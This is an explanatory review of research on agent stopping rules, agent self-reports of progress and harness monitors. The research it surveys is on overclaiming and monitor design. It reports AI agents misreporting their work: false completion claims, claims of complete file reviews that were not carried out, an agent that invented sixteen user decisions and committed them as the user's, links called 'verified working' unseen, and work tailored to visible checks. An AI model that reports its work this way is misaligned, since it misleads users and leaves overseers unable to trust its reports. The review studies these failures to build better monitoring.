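Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, looked up how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether an agent continues after a turn. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model generates, usually in one of these forms:

- A fixed phrase. In CAMEL, the loop ends when the phrase appears in a reply. The status block in Ralph works in much the same way.
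- A special tool. In smolagents, the agent finishes by calling a tool named "final_answer".
- A turn without a tool call. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK both treat this as the end of the run.

Three of the other frameworks use their own code to decide when to stop, for example after a defined event or a maximum number of iterations. CrewAI's documentation gives no rule for a normal finish. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage, not at random, so the count can't be used to estimate the share among all frameworks.

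Under the third rule, an agent can end its run by accident. If it writes that it will check the logs next but doesn't call a tool, the harness stops. OpenHands has a status for being stuck, but it sets this run's status to "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task. A dashboard of finished runs would therefore include runs that ended only because the agent wrote a comment partway through the task.

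### Stage tags on τ²-bench

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can report progress accurately. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a phone company or a shop, and added an instruction to end every message to the customer with one of four tags.

| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act but has changed nothing yet |
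| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task isn't finished |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

A program works out the correct tag before it checks the agent's answer. It replays the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state. The state doesn't show whether the agent has gathered enough information, so the program accepts either of the first two tags until that state changes.

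Of the 11 models that attempted all the phone company tasks, seven included a tag in at least 93.2% of the messages that needed one. The other four did so in 10.1% or fewer, so a monitor that relied on their tags would have had few to read. Among the seven, accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
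| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (JSON removed) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (JSON removed) | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually reported their stage correctly at the beginning and end of a run but almost always got it wrong in between, when progress information is most useful for monitoring. Across the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the valid but wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed, which would look like a stall to a monitor. The rest reported completion too early, which is false progress.

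Checking the tags more often wouldn't average out these errors, because they cluster within runs. In 67% of the GPT-4.1 runs with at least two scorable mid-task reports, all of those reports were wrong. A run can still succeed when its tags are wrong, as one GPT-5.5 run did even though both of its mid-task tags indicated that the agent hadn't changed anything yet.

Some newer models were much more accurate mid-task but often understated progress once the task was complete. Astra's mid-task tags were all correct, but after completion it named an earlier stage more than half the time. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern, with 94.7% of its tags correct mid-task and 63.6% after completion.

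Of Astra's 70 errors after completion, 18 came after it had correctly transferred the customer to a human, and 42 came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because the scoring program can read the state of the customer's phone directly, while the agent may have to wait for the customer to describe it. Waiting for confirmation adds a few messages, which is usually a smaller problem than stopping early.

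### How strict parsing changed the scores

Astra's results also depend on how the program reads the tags. The model wrapped all 1,091 of its replies in JSON, so the strict parser rejected every tag and scored it 0% at all three stages. The table shows its scores with the wrapper removed. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrapped about a third of its replies in JSON, and removing the wrapper raised its mid-task score from 28.6% to 42.3%.

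The strict score measures what a harness with that parser would receive, and the other score measures what the model reported. A team that switched from GPT-5.5 to Astra without changing its parser could lose every report, even though Astra's mid-task reports were far more accurate.

### Missing reports and wrong reports

Natural conversations reach each stage at unpredictable times, so Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a controlled test with 12 invented scenarios about scheduling and customer support. They wrote each conversation in advance, including the agent's earlier turns, and stopped it at five checkpoints. At four of these the agent should report its stage, and at the fifth it should call a tool without reporting. The correct answer is fixed before the model replies.

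A reply counts as correct only if the agent writes a message instead of calling a tool, includes a report, formats it properly and names the right stage. The table gives the share of correct replies for five of the seven models in the main test.

| Model | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
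| GLM-5.1 | 62.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |

These scores are low mainly because agents left out the report or called a tool instead. Agents reported the wrong stage in at most 13.6% of replies at the "one step done" checkpoint and in less than 2% elsewhere. An agent that sends meeting invitations when it should report that they still need to be sent has broken the reporting rule, but it may well be making progress. An agent can therefore score low in StageIF without being mistaken about the task.

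Two further tests support this. Putting the correct stage in the model's context barely helped, so not knowing the stage can't be the main problem. A reminder placed just before the reply raised the share of correct replies by at most 9.3 percentage points. For most models, that is far less than the gap between the earlier checkpoints and the last one.

Asking a model again about its progress corrects only some errors. When Wang and colleagues put a separate question about the stage to models that had omitted a report, 98.1% of the answers were correct, but the right answer was NEEDS_INFO every time, so the result is weaker than it looks. In another 820 cases, a model had wrongly reported completion after an unfinished step, and it repeated the claim in all of them when asked again. A harness can reasonably ask again when a report is missing, but a second claim of completion from the same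 model is no further evidence that the step is finished.

Agents can finish fewer tasks if a harness treats a missing report as a reason to stop. In a live version of the test, eight models worked on the 12 scenarios under different stopping rules, with 576 runs per rule. When the harness ended a run after a missing tag or a COMPLETED tag, agents finished 40.8% of tasks. Missing tags ended 22.7% of these runs, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. When the harness instead handed control back to the simulated user after any turn without a tool call, agents finished 53.8% of tasks.

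The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because only the first group had instructions to write tags. Two models also accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that ended because of a missing tag. In a third setup, the harness checked the task's state directly and sent agents a message to continue until they had finished. Agents completed 81.1% of tasks when the message also included advice to use default values for missing details, and 40.8% when it didn't. The wording of that message therefore made more difference than the choice between the first two rules.

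### Reports that change when progress doesn't

StageIF also shows that an agent's report can change even if the state of the task stays the same. Wang and colleagues stopped the agent after the first of two steps, for instance after it moved a meeting but before it notified the participants. In one version, the agent still had the tool for the second step and was responsible for it. In the other, the researchers removed the tool and added a field stating that another system would handle that step. The correct tag was POST_OBS in both versions.

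| Result across nine models | Agent can continue | Tool withdrawn and step reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain a report | 30.7% | 75.8% |
| Replies that falsely report completion | 6.2% | 64.4% |
| Share of reports that falsely claim completion | 20% | 85% |

Each version had about 2,100 replies. False completion rose for all nine models, by 9.2 to 87.6 percentage points. The models reported more often, and the last row shows that the content of their reports also changed.

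A follow-up with eight models separately varied whether the tool was withdrawn, whether the step was reassigned, and whether the feedback suggested a problem. Withdrawing the tool and reassigning the step each led to more false claims of completion. For most models, withdrawing the tool also led to more correct reports, because agents that could no longer act were more likely to write any report at all.

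This resembles gaming in that reported progress rose while real progress stayed the same, but the experiment doesn't show that the agents reported more progress because someone was using their reports as a measure. The reporting instructions were the same in both versions, and neither offered a reward for COMPLETED. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may have taken the tag to mean that nothing remained for this assistant to do, which would be a fair description once another system had taken over. So they don't infer that the models had a false picture of the task.

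These reports are better described as misleading. They seem to depend partly on whether the agent can or should continue, and a harness that relied on them would record the task as finished before anyone had notified the participants. Researchers could test for gaming by varying what the agent gains from claiming completion while keeping its tools and responsibilities the same. They could test the more innocent explanation, that the agent means only that its own part is finished, by adding a separate tag for that. Until these tests are done, completion reports deserve extra suspicion in systems that pass work between agents or withdraw tools during a run.

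### Claims of finished work

Agents' claims of success are much more reliable on some tasks than on others. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to control a robot and end each attempt by calling a "done" tool with a report and an optional claim of success. An agent using Astra claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts and 3 of its 20 failures, so 95% of its claims were correct. For two setups using Opus, the figure was about 73%.

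Claims about how thoroughly an agent worked can be much less reliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review collections of files that fitted within their context windows. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. By that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they didn't mention that they had missed any files.

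Only 366 runs covered every file, so a claim of a complete review was true at most 47% of the time (366 / (366 + 409)). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read every file. The number of files read is a poor measure of progress, but here it was enough to disprove a specific claim.

Some claims can't be checked from the agent's work. In a small controlled test in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, an agent claimed to have improved a product in all 54 cycles, but simulated users showed no gain or a loss in 56% of them, so the agent's reports were no help in telling good cycles from bad ones. A second model that read the whole product and the latest change did little better, since 44% of the cycles it accepted had made the product worse. The problem disappeared on a task where success was visible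 in the product itself.

High rates of false success also need careful reading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signalled completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps. That figure is a share of failures, not of success claims. If those agents failed only 10% of the time and always claimed success when they succeeded, about 8% of their success claims would be false.

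### Overselling in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research lab Transluce, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the SWE-chat collection by Baumann and colleagues and the rest from Transluce itself. One of its measures was overselling, in which an agent leads the user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric. It had to find the agent's claims, look for supporting evidence in the tool results and decide whether a reasonable user would be misled.

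| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers, and the agent invented a decision for each and committed them to a file as the user's choices. In a milder case, an agent listed a link in a page's sidebar as "verified working" when it couldn't see the page.

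The severe rates are better supported than the overall ones. Transluce refined the rubric on 100 random sessions, compared the judge's results with a small hand-labelled set, and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict. It didn't run that last check on the milder cases, which make up nearly all of the 34.7%, and it doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the human labels.

The rates are also per session, and one unsupported claim is enough to count a session even if the agent later corrects it, so they don't mean that a third of agents' statements are false. Opus 4.6 accounts for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions judged, so the result mostly describes one model. The difference between the two sources may come from their tasks, users or models, and the study can't separate these.

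An unsupported claim doesn't necessarily mean the work failed. TraceProbe found claims of completion without a passing test more often in failed runs on one benchmark, but more often in successful runs on another.

### What a report can contribute

A self-report is most useful when it gives the monitor something specific to check. A plan can explain why an agent has spent ten steps reading, and the monitor can check whether its next actions follow the plan. A report that names a blocker is even more useful. If the agent reports that the source folder is read-only, the harness can test this by trying to write a file and, if the write fails, send someone a request to restore access.

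Claims about results are more useful when the harness can check them. It can check "all 60 tests pass" by running the tests again, but "everything works" is too vague to check this way. A monitor should also record a missing report separately from a negative one, because the agent may just have kept working or used the wrong format.

The agent's own report isn't enough to establish that the result is correct or to decide whether the harness should stop the run. In the billing example, the agent could truthfully report after its 900-line rewrite that all 60 tests pass, without knowing that it had broken the PDF export. A stopping rule can require evidence along with the report, but the evidence has to cover the part of the program that might be broken.

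## Tests of monitors that look for results

A monitor that requires evidence before marking a task as done must also cover the hours before that, when there is little to check. Researchers have tested a few designs. Some use repeated errors and edit counts only to decide when to look more closely. Others count work only after a program has checked it.

### Repeated errors in good and bad runs

*TokenEconomizer*, the cost-control system whose judging model reads a digest of activity counts, began with a study of 60 ordinary runs. Its designers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on ten SWE-bench tasks from each of six projects. They counted an error as repeated if its first line matched that of an earlier error in the same run, ignoring numbers, memory addresses and file paths.

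| | Succeeded | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated an error | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Never repeated one | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| All runs | 50 | 10 | 17% |

Nine of the ten failures contained a repeated error, but so did 36 of the 50 successes. A repeated error therefore raises the chance of failure only from 17% to 20%, an even smaller increase than the one for search loops on SWE-bench Verified. A rule that halted every run at its first repeated error would have stopped four successful runs for each failing one. The absence of a repeated error looks more informative, since it lowers the chance of failure to 7%, but that figure is based on a single failure among 15 runs.

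Stopping runs at their first repeated error would also save less than it seems to. About 51% of all spending came after that point, but more than half of that went to runs that later succeeded. A limit on run length that works for one project could be useless for another. Failed runs on Matplotlib averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, while on Sphinx, a documentation tool, the averages were 36 and 31.

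### A guard that redirects before it stops

The designers responded with a guard that acts in stages:

1. After every tool call, a simple rule checks for repeated errors, a large number of error outputs or an unusually long run. This needs no call to a model.
2. If the rule fires, a judging model reads the digest and decides whether the agent is stuck. It does this at most once every five turns, and less often after it has found the run productive.
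3. If the judge finds the agent stuck with a confidence of at least 0.7, the agent gets a short message that describes the repetition and suggests a different approach.
4. If the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the guard ends the run.

The guard learns what counts as unusually long from each project's earlier successes. The turn budget is

B = 1.25 × Q₉₀,

where Q₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the number of turns in those runs. If 90% of a project's successful runs took at most 32 turns, B is 40. Passing turn 40 only makes the judge look.

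There is also a forced stop, which the judge can't prevent. It ends a run that has reached 2.5 × B turns, or 100 in this example, if all of the following are true:

- The agent has edited one file at least four times, or has edited at least three different files.
- At least six tool outputs contained errors.
- At least 20% of the failing outputs repeated an earlier error.

Here a count of edited files is a sign of a stall, whereas in Ralph a changed file is a sign of progress. Neither is strong evidence on its own. A routine fix with a test and a changelog entry touches three files, and if there are six failing outputs, two repeats are enough to meet the last condition. Many long attempts at a hard task would probably meet all three conditions, so it is mainly the turn budget that separates good runs from bad.

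The budget can be too low. In one task on xarray, a library for labelled data, B was 10.25 turns, which means nearly all earlier successes had taken about eight turns or fewer. The guard stopped the run after 25 turns, when the agent had made seven edits to one file and received 14 error outputs. A run without the guard had failed on the same task after 32 turns, so stopping probably did no harm. But a project whose first tasks are easy will get a low budget, and its first hard task may look like a stall. The budget could also shrink over time, because the guard stops some long runs that might have succeeded and raised it.

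Redirecting an agent before ending its run limits the damage from such mistakes. In a Sphinx task, the agent made 11 edits to one file in 18 turns without running a test, and the same failure appeared three times. The judge found it stuck with a confidence of 0.72, barely over the threshold. After the redirecting message, the agent looked at the existing tests, ran them and finished in 31 turns. Another run of the task without the guard also succeeded, in 42 turns, so ending the first run at turn 18 would have been a false stall.

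### Savings and lost successes

The designers tested the guard alone on 277 tasks, running each three times.

| Model in Claude Code | Change in cost | Success without the guard | Success with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The costs include the judge's own tokens. Opus's fall of 1.4 percentage points is about four of the 277 tasks in each pass. It could be chance, although it is larger than the usual variation between passes. The guard stopped about ten Opus runs per pass. If all four lost successes were among them, about 40% of the stops were false stalls. Some redirects may also have sent an agent away from a good idea. The paper doesn't report what the stopped runs would have done if they had continued.

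For Opus, setting the model to medium reasoning effort was better value than the guard alone. It saved 16.8%, about three times as much, and reduced the success rate by nearly the same amount, to 72.2%. The complete system saved 30.9% at a success rate of 73.0%, mostly by removing unused tools from the agent's context and telling it facts about the project that it would otherwise rediscover. Stopping bad runs apparently saves little when most runs succeed.

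### Evidence behind every claim

A monitor also has to decide when a run has succeeded. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tests a rule called Evidence-Carrying Termination, under which an agent can finish only by submitting a certificate that a program can check. The rule uses three documents:

- The contract lists every answer the task requires, along with the dates, subjects and calculations that each answer may involve. The agent doesn't write it.
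- The ledger contains a receipt for each tool call, with its result, its scope and whether it succeeded. Software outside the agent keeps it.
- The certificate comes from the agent. For each required answer, it gives a value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that connects them.

Suppose an agent has to report the total March sales of three shops. It must submit a certificate that cites a successful March receipt for each shop and names addition as the calculation. The checker then adds the three figures itself. If the agent cites a February receipt, omits a shop or gets the total wrong, the checker rejects the certificate and gives a reason, and the run continues.

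Liu first took 36 finished tasks and damaged each in eight ways, for example by removing an answer, changing a value after the agent had retrieved it or citing a receipt that didn't exist. None of the resulting 288 cases should have counted as complete, and Evidence-Carrying Termination accepted none of them. An existing stopping program, the "critic core", accepted 252, missing seven of the eight kinds of damage on every task. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 and refused to accept 18 of the 36 undamaged tasks. Liu designed the faults to match what the certificate has to establish, which makes Evidence-Carrying Termination's perfect score less impressive.

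In a second experiment, agents could respond to a rejection with up to three more tool calls. Half of the runs started with all the necessary evidence, and half started with some of it missing but obtainable. The "controller" in the table is the critic core plus the program that normally surrounds it.

| What decides when to stop | Stopped without support, of 66 incomplete starts | Finished with support, of all 132 runs | Average turns |
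|---|---|---|---|
| Critic core | 47 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Controller | 40 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

Neither the controller nor the new rule held back any run that started with complete evidence. Subtracting those 66 runs from the totals leaves 26 supported finishes from incomplete starts for the controller and 31 for the new rule, a difference that could be chance. The new rule had a larger effect on the other incomplete starts. The controller let 40 end in unsupported answers that looked finished, while under the new rule 35 remained unfinished and the harness detected this. The new rule took 0.90 more turns and 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller, which added about a quarter of a cent. The added cost is small partly because the tasks are small.

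The certificate shows that an answer follows from the record, but not that the record is true or that the contract lists the right requirements. If the contract for the billing task omitted the PDF export, the agent could break the export and still finish. Liu's tasks are also invented lookups and calculations, which a program can easily repeat, while a claim like "the new code is easy to maintain" doesn't rest on a calculation of that kind.

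### Counting only accepted units

Some tasks consist of many similar pieces, and for these a count can be a good measure of progress if each piece has to pass a check first. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, call an agent's ability to keep going until it reaches the requested number "quantitative goal persistence". Their count at step *t* is

valid count = number of distinct items *x* submitted by step *t* with A(*x*) = 1,

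where A(*x*) is 1 if the verifier accepts the item and 0 otherwise. Submitting one correct file five times adds one to the count, and submitting five wrong files adds nothing. The task is complete when the count reaches the target, whatever the agent reports. The verifier keeps the record and never reveals the list of valid items.

Cai and colleagues compared three controllers, the programs that carry out an agent's actions, on two sets of tasks. In the first set, agents had to search three Python projects for 10 to 100 files or other items that fitted a description. In the second, they had to finish 3 to 20 small data checks and repairs, each with its own checking program. The standard controller let the agent stop at any time. The gated controller did not let the agent stop until the count reached the target. The state-tracking controller also recorded what the agent had already searched,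 submitted or completed. The table gives success rates in one of the two harnesses they tested.

| Tasks and model | Standard | Gated | State-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items, GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3% | 2.8% | 72.2% |
| Finding items, GPT-4.1 | 30.6% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| Finding items, GPT-5.4 | 16.7% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Checks and repairs, GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Checks and repairs, GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
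| Checks and repairs, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

Refusing to let the agent stop early did little, and it could make failed attempts use more of the budget. Such a gate is useful only if the agent can turn the extra steps into results. In the other harness, GPT-5.4 gave up early in 46% of its attempts at the checks and repairs. With the gate, it used its whole budget every time and still didn't complete a single unit.

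Under the standard controller, about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's submissions while it was finding items repeated earlier ones. A dashboard that counted submissions would have overstated how much accepted work the agent produced.

The state-tracking controller's advantage came partly from doing some of the agent's work, as well as from better monitoring. When an agent repeated a search, the controller moved on to the next page of results, and it could submit items that the agent had already seen. In a test with GPT-4.1, removing the ability to submit items lowered the success rate from 72.2% to 44.4%. Users may want this help, but it makes the controller more than a monitor. On finding items with GPT-5.4, general-purpose memory systems did nearly as well as the controller, reaching 72.2%, but they did poorly with the smallest model.

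Commercial agents had trouble with large counts too. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each found 50 items in seven of nine tasks but 100 items in only three of nine. Telling them to keep a checklist didn't change these numbers. Newer models may do better, but the method would still need a verifier that can judge each unit during the run.

### Change and quality in a revised answer

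When an agent keeps revising one answer, there are no units to count. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* measures how much the meaning changes from one draft to the next. A program converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The change is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two drafts' embeddings, so it is 0 when the meaning is the same and grows as the drafts differ more. The loop stops after two changes in a row below 0.06. A judging model scores quality separately.

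The table follows one question from the study, whether cypress and ajuga are both genera.

| Draft | Words | Change from previous draft | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The answer grew tenfold, but nearly all of the improvement came with the second draft. The fourth draft added 52 words, barely changed the meaning and scored slightly lower. Neither an answer's length nor how much it changed between drafts measures its quality.

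On 60 test questions, a loop that stopped when the meaning of its drafts settled used 38% fewer tokens than always writing six drafts, with about the same average quality. When the judge scored each draft during the run, so that the loop could also stop when quality no longer rose, the answers didn't improve and the loop used 129% more tokens than the six drafts, because the scoring used more tokens than stopping early saved.

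The study is an undemanding test of stopping rules because revision didn't help. Keeping the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and had the highest average score of any practical rule. Choosing each question's best draft in hindsight would have raised the score by 0.115, but part of that gain is probably illusory, since picking the highest of several noisy scores favours drafts that were scored too high by chance. The questions were short, and one small model wrote, criticised and judged the drafts.

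### Partial credit on long tasks

Milestones extend checked units to tasks whose parts differ. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of 46 long tasks into subtasks and give the run a score of

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where r is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. A grading program calculates R from the files, test results and other evidence left at the end of the run.

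Of the 782 runs by the 17 models, only 50 reached the success threshold of 0.95. Another 491 scored between 0.05 and 0.95. Pass or fail grading would count these as failures, along with the 241 runs that achieved almost nothing, so partial credit is useful for comparing models.

A high R doesn't mean that a run is likely to pass. Of the 140 runs that finished with an R of at least 0.75, only 50 passed. If a task has five equally weighted subtasks and an agent completes four in a way that makes the fifth impossible, R is 0.8, but V, the chance of finishing correctly, is close to zero. Conversely, an agent that has just found the cause of a fault may have an R of zero and a high V. Li and colleagues graded only finished runs, so they didn't test whether a live monitor could use R to decide which runs to continue.

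The scores did reveal agents that stopped too soon. In 14 runs, the agent ended the run itself with a score between 0.75 and 0.95. Seven models stopped on the same task at between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to weak self-checking. The seven models may also have stopped at nearly the same point because the instructions didn't make the last requirement clear.

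Completed milestones can also stop working. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 98 milestones, each a group of related changes, from the histories of seven software projects. Agents build each milestone on top of their own earlier work. Models that score above 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38.03% here, on a score that combines adding new features with avoiding regressions (faults in things that used to work). No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones.

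Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a steady rate while their ability to avoid regressions levelled off, and that early faults eventually delayed later work. These problems would not be visible in a tally of completed milestones, because it can only rise. If an agent completes ten milestones and the tenth breaks three earlier ones, the tally is ten but only seven work. A monitor should therefore rerun the earlier checks and report how many milestones pass now.

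### When milestones become proxies

A milestone is only a proxy for the finished task, and it can fail in the same ways as a file count. An agent that writes its own milestones can choose easy ones. If every milestone counts equally, nine simple conversions can give a score of 0.9 before the final switch to the new system, which is the only part that matters to users. Giving the last step most of the weight corrects the final score, but then the score barely moves for most of the run. It may be better to keep two numbers, one for accepted pieces and one for whether the whole thing works.

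Agents that can run the visible checks also sometimes tailor their work to them, as in the data table experiment by Ma and colleagues. Li and colleagues give most of the weight to hidden checks and little to public ones. Many of the hidden checks generate harder inputs, with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, so an agent can't pass by fixing only the visible examples.

A hidden check is no longer effectively hidden if the harness reports every failure to the agent, because the agent can adjust its work until the failures disappear. One solution is to send the results only to a person. Another is to rotate the checks by drawing new inputs each time, so that a fix for one set of inputs doesn't guarantee a pass on the next. Rotation doesn't help if every version of the check omits the same requirement.

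A human reviewer can notice a missing requirement, but can't read everything. Suppose an agent has completed 120 units, 12 of which are faulty. A reviewer who examines 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty unit, if they recognise faults on sight. The sample has to be random, because an agent or a busy manager would tend to choose the most presentable work.

End-to-end use catches faults in how units work together. Someone uses the finished program for a real job, such as producing last month's invoices, and checks whether the result is right. This would have revealed the broken PDF export at once if the job included a PDF. But this kind of test is slow and covers only the parts of the program that the job uses.

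### A small change that spreads

The number of files touched can be a useful warning. Programmers call a change "shotgun surgery" when it should be simple but requires small edits in many places. It often means that one responsibility is scattered across the project, and every extra place is another chance to miss an edit. A person would find these edits tedious and might stop to ask whether there was a better way. An agent can edit 30 files in a few minutes, so tedium no longer serves as a warning.

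The useful measure is the number of files touched per accepted unit, compared with the number the work should need. Suppose the first 30 units of a migration touch two files each and the next ten touch nine each. A chart of total files would make the agent seem to be speeding up, while the count per unit would show that each unit now touches more files.

A harmless rename can also touch a hundred files, so a high file count is a reason to look at the change, not to halt the run. *TokenEconomizer* counts edits to several files toward a forced stop only when they occur with errors and an unusually long run. It doesn't test the file count separately, so its results don't show how often stopping on that count alone would be right.

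### A monitor for a two-day migration

These pieces can be combined for a long job. Suppose an agent has 48 hours to move a program to a new database, and the program has 120 queries spread over 70 files. Each query is one unit. The harness accepts a query when its old and new versions return the same rows from a saved copy of the data and the related tests pass. The harness keeps a list of accepted queries that the agent can't edit.

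| Signal | What it helps to find out | What the monitor may do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log growth | Whether the process is alive | Check for a long-running command, then restart from saved work | In use in Bernstein, no published error rates |
| Distinct queries accepted | How much work has passed a check | Direct the agent to the next unfinished query | Tested by Cai and colleagues on small tasks |
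| Accepted queries that still pass | Whether new work is breaking old work | Pause new conversions until the agent repairs the old ones | Problem measured by Deng and colleagues, response is advice |
| Repeated errors or a query over its turn budget | Whether the agent may be stuck | Consult a judging model, then redirect once | Tested in *TokenEconomizer* on bug fixes |
| Files touched per query | Whether a change is spreading | Ask a person to look at the diff | Advice |
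| A blocker reported by the agent | Whether the agent needs outside help | Test the claim, then send it to a person | Handover tested by Chen and colleagues, testing the claim is advice |
| Diff volume and tokens | How much there is to review and pay for | Schedule reviewers and enforce the spending limit | Advice |

Of the signals in the table, only the spending limit can end the migration early. If the agent is still stuck on a query after a redirect, the monitor saves the attempt, adds the query to a list for a person and lets the agent start the next one. The guard in *TokenEconomizer* ends the run, but this monitor lets it continue because one bad query doesn't justify abandoning the other 119.

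The turn budget is based on earlier successes, so the monitor can rely on the judging model alone for the first ten queries. If the 90th percentile of the successful queries is then 24 turns, the budget is 30. A person should move a few of the hardest queries to the front of the list, because a budget based only on easy ones would be too low.

In an invented run, the monitor might respond as follows.

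| Hour | Event | Files touched | Queries accepted so far | Accepted queries that still pass | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent is reading and hasn't edited anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | None, because the log is growing and no error repeats |
| 14 | The same error appears five times on one query | 31 | 38 | 38 | The judge reads the digest and redirects the agent |
| 26 | A change to shared date code breaks nine queries | 58 | 81 | 72 | New conversions pause |
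| 40 | The agent reports that it is done | 74 | 120 | 118 | The harness rejects the report and returns two queries |

A rule that required early edits would have interrupted the agent at hour 3. At hour 26, the number of files touched and the total number of queries accepted were both rising, and only the repeated checks revealed the damage.

When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness should require all of this evidence:

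- All 120 queries pass together, in a fresh copy of the final commit.
- A search finds no remaining use of the old database, apart from exceptions that a person has approved.
- The full test suite passes when the harness runs it.
- The queries give correct results on a second set of data that the agent hasn't seen.
- A person has reviewed 20 randomly chosen queries, and the agent has fixed any fault found there and looked for the same fault elsewhere.
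- Someone has completed a normal day's work on a test copy of the program.

Each item should include the commit it applies to, because evidence about an earlier version doesn't establish that the current code works. This requirement adapts the receipts in Liu's certificate. Li and colleagues use hidden data in a similar way for grading. The full list is advice, and none of these studies tested the complete monitor.

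### Auditing the monitor

A team should record the monitor's errors as well as the agent's. To find false stalls, the team can randomly choose half of the flagged queries and let the agent continue without a redirect, within the same spending limit. If the agent then finishes a query correctly, its flag was a false stall. Comparing the two halves also shows whether redirects help.

One migration won't produce enough cases to estimate the false stall rate precisely. If the monitor flags a tenth of the queries, there are 12 flags, and only six go without a redirect. If the agent finishes three of those six, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If it finishes 20 of 40 such cases, gathered over several migrations, the range narrows to about 35% to 65%.

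The team can find false progress by checking the random sample of 20 queries that the harness accepted, and from any faults that the hidden data or the day's work reveals. The false progress rate is the share of sampled queries that are wrong. A sample with no wrong queries is limited evidence, because if 15 of the 120 queries were faulty, a random sample of 20 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

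When the audit finds a fault, the team should find out which check let it through and add a case that would have caught it. It should keep some of the new cases hidden and draw a fresh sample for the next audit. Otherwise the monitor's measured error rate will improve partly because the team has fitted the checks to faults it already knows.
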